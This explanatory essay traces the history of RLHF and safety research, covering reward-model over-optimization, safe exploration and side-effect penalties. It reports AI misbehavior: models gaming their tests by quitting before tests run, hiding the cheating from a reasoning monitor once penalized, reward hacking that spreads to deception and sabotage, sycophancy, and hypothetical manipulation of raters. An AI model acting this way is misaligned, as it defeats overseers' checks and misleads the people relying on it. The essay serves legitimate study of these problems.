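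The pleas for help may come from a bias the team found in the final version of the small reward model, which gave higher scores to summaries that ended with a request for advice. This bias does little harm when the model scores ordinary summaries of relationship posts, but it becomes a serious fault when a policy is optimized to maximize the score.

### Best of N, and a word-overlap score

The same project tried a simpler optimization method, best-of-N sampling. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, the reward model scores each one, and the program keeps the summary with the highest score. This needs no further training, and a larger N means stronger optimization.

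It is possible to work out exactly how far best-of-N moves from the original model. Rank every text the model might write by its reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The winner of N samples lands at position u with density N·u^(N−1), because any of the N samples can win and the other N − 1 must all land below it. The drift in nats is the average logarithm of this density over the winners. The average of ln u for a winner is −1/N, which gives

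KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Picking the best of 64 samples therefore gives a KL divergence from the starting policy of ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.17 nats. Each doubling of a large N adds only about 0.69 nats. Reaching 18 nats this way would take nearly 180 million samples for every post, so in practice RL can move a policy much farther from its starting point than best-of-N can.

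Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap. They tried N up to 2,048, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6.6 nats. Summaries selected by ROUGE peaked in quality sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than those selected by any of three reward models.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time on pairs from the supervised models, but only about 50 percent on pairs from the feedback model, which is no better than chance. The larger reward model still agreed with labelers 62 percent of the time on those harder pairs. Over-optimization therefore affects fixed formulas like ROUGE as well as learned rewards, and the reward learned from people withstood more of it than ROUGE did.

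### Why the failure appears in games and in text

A reward model can be accurate on behavior like its training examples and wrong about other behavior. In Atari, the examples were clips of the agents that played while people were labeling. For the robot arm, they came from demonstrations and earlier policies, and in the summarization project they were summaries by Reddit users and a few models. Optimization then produces behavior that none of these sources would have produced, so the reward model has to extrapolate, as it did in Pong.

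Human comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of the texts a language model can write. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which can write about 10^216 different texts of 48 tokens, whereas OpenAI had about 65,000 comparisons. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that the reward model is bound to assign inaccurate values to texts unlike those it was trained on, and that collecting enough feedback to prevent this is impractical.

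Random error in the reward model is a separate problem, and by itself it would not make quality fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, both with normal distributions. Choosing a text for its high score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise:

expected true gain = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality varies three times as much as the noise, three quarters of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. The improvement would be smaller than the gain in score, but more optimization would always help. In the experiments, quality rose and then fell, so something besides noise must have been involved.

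Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make this argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. They had seen this happen in other experiments with instruction-following models.

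### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing the whole curve with human labels would have been very expensive. Gao and colleagues, all at OpenAI, instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of texts. They then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

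They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − β·d)

RL: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Both depend on the method and on the reward model. For best-of-N, R is highest where d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats). At d = 5 (25 nats), it falls back to zero, the score of the starting policy.

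Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, about 10 nats. There is more reason to doubt the RL formula, because it implies an infinitely steep improvement at the start.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies trained against them reached a higher peak in quality. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers had expected a more capable policy to exploit the reward model sooner. But they tested only two policy sizes, and warned that a policy able to manipulate its reward model deliberately might not follow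 these curves.

Their result on the KL penalty was also unexpected. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the training early would. At the same distance, the penalized policies earned higher scores from the small reward model. The mathematics of the penalty implies this increase but not an improvement in quality, and quality did not improve in these experiments. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far a policy moves in each update, which slowed the drift even without a penalty.

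The RL formula also suggests how much fresh labels help. If developers divide the same total distance into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β·d·log k. Four stages would add about 1.39·β·d. This agrees with the experience in Atari and on the robot arm, but the calculation assumes α and β stay the same from stage to stage, and the paper did not test it.

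The curves date from 2022 and describe models of the GPT-3 generation, so their general shape is more useful now than their constants. They also leave out labelers' mistakes. The gold model was right by definition, so the experiment had no equivalent of the 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. In real training, a policy can exploit the labelers as well as the model trained to imitate them.

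### What text changed

Over-optimization was almost the same problem in language as in games, but text made it easier to study. Anyone can read a 48-token summary in a few seconds and see that it shouldn't end with "pls halp". Cabi and colleagues had to run a policy on a physical arm to find a delusion, and Ibarz and colleagues had to look for loopholes in videos of play. Best-of-N is also simple with text, because a model can answer the same prompt thousands of times and the discarded answers have no effect.

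Unlike an untrained Atari agent, a pretrained language model also gives researchers a reference point, so they can stop training while the policy is still close to the original model. The expert demonstrations used in 2018 provided a partial reference point, but only for situations the expert had recorded. Imitating them could also hold an agent back. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the pressure to imitate, the agent did better in Enduro, where the expert had played poorly, and worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

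Distance from the anchor is an imperfect warning, however. RL moves many more nats from the anchor than best-of-N does for the same improvement, so no single distance signals over-optimization for every method. Gao and colleagues also noted that a very small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behavior substantially. Inspecting the outputs is easy only while the texts are short and the exploits crude, and a misleading hundred-page report would be harder to recognize than the fridge summary.

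### Automatically checked tasks, 2025–2026

Developers now do much of their RL on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. Such a checker has no training data, so it has no unfamiliar region where its scores become arbitrary. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason using fixed rules for correctness. It said it avoided neural reward models in that training because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale RL.

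Automatic checks also have loopholes, because a program can pass the tests without working. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), by a team at OpenAI that included Leo Gao, described a model that learned during training to make programs quit before all the tests had run, or to skip the tests. This is closer to the CoastRunners boat than to the over-optimized summaries, since the flaw was in a rule that people had written. The model often stated its plan in its written reasoning, where a second model could detect it. When the researchers penalized such statements in training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

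Such habits can spread beyond the tasks where a model learns them. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work in unrelated tests. They had first given the model information about the cheats, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen without such help. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread, but the model still cheated.

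Learned reward models remain in use for requests whose answers no program can check, and policies still exploit them. DeepSeek used them for general requests in its final stage of RL, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. Limiting the steps in this way amounts to early stopping, the effect Gao and colleagues had attributed to the KL penalty.

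The labels themselves can also teach a policy the wrong behavior, as they did in Pong and Breakout. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the signal that had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer flattery, so even a perfectly accurate model of their ratings would have rewarded it.

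## DeepMind's later turn to language

While OpenAI was training GPT-2 and its successors on human preferences, DeepMind's safety researchers mostly kept working on agents in simulated environments. In 2019 and 2020 they studied side effects in grid worlds, asked people to judge hypothetical behavior before an agent tried it, and built REALab, a simulated world where agents can tamper with their own feedback.

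Some of their work was theoretical. In 2019, Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg used causal influence diagrams to work out which parts of its surroundings an agent would benefit from changing. In these diagrams, arrows run from the agent's decision to whatever it affects, including its reward. One case was a question-answering system whose answers can change the facts that determine its reward. If it predicts that a bank will fail, and customers believe it and withdraw their money, the prediction comes true. Such a system can cause harm through words alone, but the researchers analyzed it without training a language model.

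In 2019, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues at DeepMind looked for ways to stop a language model from writing more negatively about some groups of people than about others. They did not use human judgments as a reward. One of the colleagues, Vishal Maini, had worked on the 2018 agenda.

### Virtual agents that follow instructions

The safety team's own experiments with language took place in a game-like world. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that he, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic worked in 2019 on getting virtual characters to follow instructions in ordinary language. He recalls that the method combined imitation with human feedback, but he gives no results. He also believes that everyone at DeepMind who worked on language in 2018 and 2019 did so in game-like worlds, though Huang's project was an exception.

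A larger team, the Interactive Agents Group, later did similar work and published it in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, December 2020). The team thanked Leike, Ngo and Martic for discussions, which supports Ngo's account of a connection between the two efforts.

The setting is the Playroom, a 3D simulation of randomly furnished rooms full of toys. An agent sees a small image of the room, reads and writes text with a vocabulary of about 550 words, and can move, look around and grab things. To collect examples, the researchers had pairs of people play short games. One player, the setter, received a general prompt, such as to ask the other player to lift something. The setter then looked around the room and typed a specific instruction, which the other player, the solver, carried out. In one game the setter typed "please lift the object next to the magenta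 table", probably meaning a red toy airplane. The solver lifted a blue keyboard near the same table instead, and the researchers counted the game as a success.

People played 610,608 of these games, which lasted 55 seconds on average. That is about 13 months of play or, counting both players' time, roughly the two years the team reports.

Abramson and colleagues explained why they started with imitation instead of human feedback. An untrained agent in the Playroom almost never succeeds. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a person has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success, and nearly all the verdicts are the same. The most information that a yes-or-no verdict can carry, in bits, depends on the success rate p:

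H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A person's verdict on whether an agent succeeded conveys 1 bit of information when the agent succeeds half the time. When the agent succeeds one time in a thousand, a verdict conveys about 0.011 bits on average, so a person would have to give almost 90 verdicts to convey as much. Comparing two failures, as labelers did in 2017, avoids part of this problem because one failure can be better than another. But the researchers still expected progress to stall early on. They concluded that an agent should first learn to behave roughly as people do, and that human judgments would be useful after that.

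OpenAI's 2020 summarization project also used imitation first and comparisons second. The main difference was that OpenAI could take example texts and summaries from the internet, whereas DeepMind had to record people playing in the Playroom.

The agent learned partly by predicting a human player's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token. This method has a known weakness. A small mistake can take the agent into a situation that no person in the recordings was ever in, where it is likely to make another mistake. The team therefore trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell recordings of people from recordings of the agent. If D is the probability that the discriminator gives to a recording showing a person, the agent's reward is

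r = −ln(1 − D)

A recording to which the discriminator assigns a 10 percent chance of being human receives a reward of 0.11, and one with a 90 percent chance receives 2.30. RL on this reward teaches the agent to return to situations that people would be in. The discriminator does the job of a reward model, but it learns from demonstrations, so nobody has to judge which behavior is better. For most of the training, a copy of the agent played the setter, so no person had to be present.

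Human raters then watched the solver and judged it successful in 20 percent of games when it was trained by imitation alone. Extra exercises that linked words to images raised this to 37 percent, adding the discriminator raised it to 47 percent, and replaying real people's instructions in half of the discriminator's training games raised it to 57 percent. People succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. When people gave the best agent instructions live, it succeeded in 59 percent of games.

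The team also removed all of the roughly 23,000 games that contained an orange duck, while keeping games with other orange objects and ducks of other colors. An agent trained on the remaining games could lift an orange duck on request almost as reliably as one trained on everything. The test covered only one combination of words, although the researchers picked it at random.

The team did not train agents on the raters' verdicts. It did train a network to predict those verdicts in games that involved carrying out instructions, and hoped to optimize agents against it later. The network scored 82 percent on games between people but only 62 percent on games by the best agent, where guessing would score 50 percent and other human raters averaged 90. It ranked agents well by their success rates, but it would probably have been easy to exploit as a reward for individual games, given what Ibarz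 and colleagues had seen with frozen reward models in Atari. The published project therefore had the parts needed for reward modeling but had not yet combined them.

Abramson and colleagues presented the Playroom as a way to build agents that interact naturally with people and help them, not as a safety experiment. The work continued after DeepMind had a large language model. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (December 2021) describes a much more capable agent that tidied a room without any researcher telling it to.

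### Whether language needs a world

According to Ngo, the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could match people at most mental work, believed it would need some kind of body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, described his version of this belief to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine* (2026; chapter excerpted in UX Magazine). Hassabis used to think that a system that had read all of Wikipedia would know a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass smashes or how heavy a glass feels in the hand.

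A database from the 1990s could contain the statement that a dog has legs, but it could not connect the word "legs" to the right part of a photograph. Researchers call this the grounding problem. Hassabis thought a machine could make such connections only by acting, either as a robot or in a simulation. He told Mallaby that grounding was "the first thing I misjudged".

Hassabis now thinks that language is more grounded than he had assumed, because the people who rate a model's answers have experienced the world and pass some of that experience on. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 got most of their knowledge from text before any labeler rated their answers. Hassabis also admitted that he had wrongly expected human behavior to be far too varied for any collection of text to cover. The internet's roughly 14 trillion words seem to capture most of it.

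Abramson and colleagues defended grounding more cautiously. They acknowledged that models trained on text had made dramatic progress, but pointed out that a system does not learn from text how to combine words with sight and movement, which a household robot has to do. The success of chatbots shows that a system can learn a great deal about the world without a body, but it does not refute this argument.

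### Irving's move and the start of Gopher

Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate and worked on the GPT-2 experiments, brought the opposite view to DeepMind. LawZero's biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, says he led OpenAI's Reflection team and then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. Christiano was leading the Reflection team by the time of the 2020 summarization paper. In an undated forum comment, Irving describes himself as "previously at OpenAI and now at DeepMind".

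The date of Irving's move to DeepMind is uncertain. He co-authored OpenAI's September 2019 GPT-2 paper. In a passage that Ngo quotes, Mallaby writes that Irving arrived knowing of unreleased OpenAI models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, so if Mallaby is right, Irving probably moved between late 2019 and the spring of 2020.

Mallaby credits Irving's arrival with tipping the balance at DeepMind toward language models. To persuade his new colleagues, Irving is said to have reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough". "Language Is Enough" argued that people have put what they learned from experiencing the world into words, so a model trained on those words gains much of that knowledge. Hassabis's remarks confirm that he held the opposite position and later changed his mind, but not that this paper was the reason. The story of the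 paper rests on Mallaby's book. In January 2022, the DeepMind podcast episode *Speaking of intelligence*, with Irving among the guests, still treated whether language is enough for AGI as an open question.

Irving himself gave a different argument for his work in *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP. He made essentially the same argument as OpenAI had in 2019, that methods such as debate have to be tested in real language. He said he had continued that work at DeepMind.

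He also had a practical reason. He expected alignment to involve language whatever a system's task was, so researchers would always have to study both language and the task. Choosing language as the task would leave them one less thing to study. He expected to apply the same methods later to models that also handle images.

This argument does not depend on "Language Is Enough". Even if a machine needs a body to become generally intelligent, people might still have to supervise it by talking with it. Hassabis's view of grounding is therefore compatible with Irving's view of where to begin safety research.

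Ngo recalls that Irving and his colleague Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, in 2020. Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced the model on December 8, 2021, in DeepMind's *Language modelling at scale*, which fits Ngo's account of who was involved. They presented language models as part of a broader research program and as a promising basis for advanced systems that people could use safely. Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher was significantly more accurate than existing models of its kind on many tasks, especially questions about specialized subjects.

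### Agents that can only speak

Nine months before that announcement, DeepMind researchers had published *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), their first broad account of how a language model could be misaligned. Zachary Kenton, the lead author, had also worked on the Playroom, and Irving was one of his five co-authors. The paper distinguished delegate agents, which act on a person's behalf and usually in the physical world, from language agents, which can only produce text.

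Earlier surveys of AI safety had mostly assumed delegate agents. Kenton and colleagues suspected that researchers had neglected language agents because they seemed unlikely to cause serious harm, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016. Kenton and colleagues disagreed, and gave several reasons to work on language agents soon. GPT-3 had shown rapid progress, and companies can release software faster than robots. An agent limited to text also seemed easier to control, and it could explain itself in words, if training gave it an incentive to do so truthfully. They admitted that the distinction between delegate and language agents is fuzzy, since anyone can connect a language model's output to a machine.

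Kenton and colleagues traced bad behavior to misspecification, by which they meant any mistake a designer makes in setting up a system, including its data, training method and reward. A model trained on web pages, for example, learns their biases and errors. The researchers also expected model-written text to spread across the web, so that later models would train on it and become more confident in the same mistakes.

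Designers can choose the wrong training method even when the data is correct. If people sometimes interrupt an agent, the RL algorithm Q-learning converges on a policy that ignores the interruptions, while a similar algorithm, SARSA, does not. A designer who wants the agent to ignore them could pick SARSA by accident. Designers may also fail to decide what a system should do with unfamiliar input. When someone asked GPT-3 which colorless green ideas sleep furiously, it answered as if the question made sense.

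The paper describes four kinds of behavior that can result. Kenton and colleagues adapted their definition of deception from the study of animal signals. A system deceives a person if the person notices a signal from it, which can be silence, and responds in a way that benefits the system, for instance by raising its reward. The response must also be one that would be appropriate if the signal meant that some claim was true, when the claim is false.

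This definition does not require intention, which would be hard to establish in a machine. It also separates deception from error. A summarizer that gets a name wrong and gains nothing by it has made an error, but one that invents a detail because labelers reward such details is deceiving them. The paper's example is a negotiating program from 2017 that learned to deceive by practicing against itself, although nobody had designed it to. The simulated robot hand of the same year, which only appeared to grasp an object, also fits the definition, so deception doesn't require language, though language gives a system many more ways to deceive.

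Manipulation, as Kenton and colleagues defined it, also benefits the system, but it works by bypassing a person's reasoning, putting them in a faulty state of mind or pressuring them. A language agent might flatter people, make them feel guilty or threaten to stop talking to them. Kenton and colleagues were most concerned that an agent would manipulate people into giving it better feedback, or persuade someone to let it use the internet freely. They conceded that their definition was broad enough to include a joke that depends on a false assumption. Their examples were hypothetical, but in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for flattery similar to one of them.

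The paper cited real cases of harmful content. Doctors who tested GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients found that it encouraged suicide when asked about it, and other researchers had measured strong stereotypes in popular models. As examples of gaming objectives, the paper cited OpenAI's over-optimized summaries and, again, the negotiating program, which had developed a language that worked in negotiations with copies of itself but that people could not understand.

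Kenton and colleagues ran no experiments, and they cited much more evidence on harmful content than on deception. The paper was most useful for restating older concerns in terms of language models. The table compares it with the nine problems on the 2016 and 2017 lists.

| Older problem | Place in *Alignment of Language Agents* |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Doubt that an existing penalty would work in conversation |
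| Reward hacking | Gaming of objectives, one of the four main behaviors |
| Scalable oversight | Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, so far tested only on toy problems |
| Safe exploration | None |
| Distributional shift | A source of misspecification, with GPT-3's answer to a nonsense question |
| Safe interruptibility | The choice between Q-learning and SARSA, with no example from language |
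| Absent supervisor | A short passage on systems that might pursue the training goal only as a means to another goal |
| Self-modification | None |
| Adversaries | Malicious users, left out as a separate issue |

Of the problems carried over from reinforcement-learning agents to language models, reward tampering changed the most. In a simulated world, an agent tampers with its reward by altering the device or program that delivers it. A language agent that learns from human ratings can get the same result by influencing the raters, so tampering becomes a form of manipulation.

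Research on side effects was harder to apply to language. A method DeepMind published in 2020 penalizes an agent for making possible future tasks harder, so it needs a list of those tasks. The list is simple to write for a small grid, where each task might be a final arrangement of the objects. Nobody had a comparable list for a conversation, and Kenton and colleagues left the question to future research.

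### How similar the two turns were

OpenAI published its experiments with GPT-2 and summaries in 2019 and 2020. DeepMind did not publish comparable results until 2022, so it did not make the same shift to language models in 2019–2020. During those years, however, it gained a researcher who had already made the shift at OpenAI, and it began building the model he needed.

The methods did become similar. In July 2022, Irving told Filan about GopherCite, a project that trained a language model to support its answers with quotations. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a debater might need to cite evidence to refute a lie, and Irving saw GopherCite as a step toward debates about more interesting subjects, since there are too few facts that every judge already knows. He had also found that summarization required outside knowledge. He first chose the task because a summary seemed to depend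 only on its article, but good summaries also explain jargon or convert currencies.

Another project automated part of the search for harmful content. One language model wrote about a million questions meant to provoke bad answers from a second model. A classifier then picked out the suspicious answers, leaving a much smaller set for people to check.

Sparrow, a chatbot that Irving's team fine-tuned with RLHF, was the closest counterpart to OpenAI's work. Ngo quotes Hassabis as saying of it, "I thought it wouldn't work because just using RL seemed too easy." In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled that Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions but readily wrote racist poems when the team also trained it to write poetry. This was distributional shift, which the lava bridge had tested in 2017.

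DeepMind's motives for turning to language overlapped only partly with OpenAI's. Irving wanted language models at DeepMind for the same reason as at OpenAI. For others at DeepMind, OpenAI's progress mattered more. Kenton and colleagues cited GPT-3 as a reason to study language agents, and Mallaby describes Irving warning his new colleagues that they had fallen behind in a race. DeepMind's safety researchers also needed their laboratory to build a language model first, whereas OpenAI had already built one.

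Leike, lead author of DeepMind's 2018 agenda, moved in the opposite direction from Irving. According to Ngo, he left DeepMind for OpenAI in 2021, and he went on to work with language models there.

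## Safe exploration and side effects

Safe exploration and side effects, both on the 2016 and 2017 lists of problems, seem to arise only when an agent acts on its surroundings. A robot that breaks a vase could illustrate either problem, but the remedies differ. Safe exploration concerns the harm an agent does while it is learning. Side effects are unwanted changes that the task does not require and the reward does not discourage, so even a fully trained agent may keep breaking vases.

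Both laboratories were still working on these problems when OpenAI began fine-tuning GPT-2.

### Safety Gym

On November 21, 2019, two months after the GPT-2 paper, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds in which a robot has to do a job without running into things. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei described it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They expected RL to move out of simulators because simulated people are poor substitutes for real ones. A robot learning among real people could hit someone before it learns to avoid them.

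OpenAI proposed constrained RL as the standard way to state the problem of safe exploration. Its post announcing *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary RL, the designer fixes the fine before training. If the fine is too low, the car learns to drive recklessly and pay the fines, and if it is too high, the car may learn nothing. In constrained RL, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

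Let r be the reward at each step, and let c be 1 if the agent does something unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise. The aim is then to

maximize the average of Σr, while keeping the average of Σc ≤ d

Both sums run over one episode, and d is the limit. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimizing under a limit, turns this into a single score:

score = average reward − λ (average cost − d)

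Training adjusts the policy to raise the score, while a separate rule raises the penalty λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, λ is 1, and the rule changes λ by one hundredth of the gap. If the agent averages 40 unsafe steps, λ rises to 1.15. If it averages 20, λ falls to 0.95. The control program in the GPT-2 project worked similarly, raising the KL penalty when the model had drifted beyond its target.

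Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides on a flat plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each can be assigned one of three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing whichever button lights up, or pushing a box to a target. The obstacles are forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 test environments. Their layouts change at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route.

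Ray and colleagues trained two ordinary RL algorithms, PPO and TRPO, whose reward did not depend on the hazards. They compared these with Lagrangian versions of both and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam helped develop in 2017. CPO calculates a new penalty at every update. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO's result is 1.

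| Algorithm | Reward at end of training | Cost above the limit at end of training | Rate of unsafe steps over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the limit but lost most of the reward. CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every environment, which contradicted the 2017 findings. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than those used in earlier tests of CPO. With Doggo, the Lagrangian methods kept to the limit but did not learn the task. Lagrangian PPO earned no reward on average, and Lagrangian TRPO earned about 5 percent as much as plain PPO.

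These results are better evidence of safe behavior at the end of training than of safe exploration. A run of 10 million steps that stayed exactly at the limit would still include 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard algorithms must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They thought agents with a memory of past events, or a model of their surroundings, were more promising.

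They also answered an objection from within alignment research that constraints might only move the problem, since somebody has to write the cost function and a mistake in it is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. They replied that a cost function can be learned from people's judgments, just as a reward can. They also conjectured, but did not test, that prohibitions transfer better between tasks than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both.

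### Asking people about imagined behavior

A month later, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tried to teach an agent about danger without exposing it to any. Siddharth Reddy, of the University of California, Berkeley, did the work during an internship at DeepMind.

The ReQueST method starts with recordings of an agent moving at random. A network learns from these recordings to predict what each action leads to, and a program uses the network to generate hypothetical sequences of behavior. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels. The agent acts on the learned reward only once the user is satisfied with it.

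The program searches for four kinds of imagined behavior: behavior on which several copies of the reward model disagree, behavior unlike anything labeled so far, behavior with the lowest predicted reward, and behavior with the highest. The low-reward behavior provides examples of danger. If some of the high-reward behavior turns out to be bad, the user has found a loophole before any agent could exploit it. The 2017 method could correct such mistakes only after the agent had begun to act on them.

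In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to a goal in the lower left while avoiding a trap in the upper right. During training, the agent always started at the lower left, so it had little reason to go near the trap. In the final test, it started in the opposite corner. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from real behavior in training failed 75 percent of the time.

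The size of the gap means little because Reddy and colleagues designed this test as a check in which imagined behavior was expected to do better. The users were also simulated and always gave the right label. A more serious limit is that the agent's random movements at the start may themselves be unsafe. The researchers suggested using recordings of careful experts instead, or reusing the same predictive network for many later tasks so that there would be less damage per task.

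### The vase on the conveyor belt

Side effects are hard to penalize because a designer can't list everything that an agent should leave alone. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) looked for a general penalty that would need no list. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

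The baseline is a version of the world used for comparison, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from it, and β sets how much that distance matters. A moderate β should stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps but still let it break eggs for an omelette.

The obvious baseline is the starting state of the world, but it can fail when something other than the agent changes the world. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline may take the sushi away to prevent the change. The paper calls this behavior interference.

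Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids that mistake but can cause another. In a second grid world, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and 18 steps remain. The agent loses 18 points if it leaves the vase in safety but almost nothing if it puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase then breaks and the world matches the baseline again. The agent still keeps its 50 points. Krakovna and colleagues called this behavior offsetting, and several versions of their penalty produced it in experiments.

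Their solution was to compare the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step, leaving its earlier actions unchanged. The agent then receives at most one penalty for rescuing the vase. On the next step, the vase is already off the belt in the baseline too, so an agent that stands still receives no penalty. Putting the vase back on the belt does harm only a few steps later, so the program simulates both worlds forward with the agent idle. The vase breaks in the world where the agent put it back and survives in the baseline, and the agent is penalized for the difference.

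The measure d also needs care. A simple version asks how hard it would be to return to the baseline, and charges the maximum after any irreversible act, so that breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead counts what the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all states s of max( R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0 )

R is 1 for the agent's current state, decreases with the number of steps needed to reach a state, and is 0 for a state the agent can never reach. For simplicity, suppose every reachable state counts as 1, and a room has 100 possible arrangements, all reachable from the baseline. If the agent shoves a box into a corner and leaves 40 of them reachable, d is 0.6. If it moves the box aside and leaves 90 reachable, d is 0.1. In the 2017 box world, neither move is fully reversible, so the simple measure gives both a penalty of 1 and the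 agent takes the shortcut. With relative reachability, the agent moved the box aside.

### Penalties based on future tasks

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a reason for this kind of penalty. Side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. The agent therefore earns extra reward for leaving possible later tasks easy to do, where each task is to bring about one particular state of the world. In a predictable world, a task contributes

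γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the task would take from the current state, n′ is the number it would take if the agent had done nothing, and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.9, a task that takes two steps either way contributes 0.81. If the agent's mess makes it a five-step task, it contributes 0.59. A task that would have been impossible anyway contributes nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to save the sushi from the customer.

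This paper went back to comparing the world with one in which the agent had been idle from the beginning, because the stepwise comparison also had a flaw. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise comparison penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not the agent later closes it. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no incentive to close the door.

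People want an agent to offset some effects of its actions, for example by closing a door it opened, but they do not want it to put a vase back on the conveyor belt after taking it off. A penalty that compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing encourages both. The 2020 experiments included a vase in the agent's path but not a vase on a conveyor belt, so their good results do not show whether the earlier failure, returning the vase to the belt, would recur.

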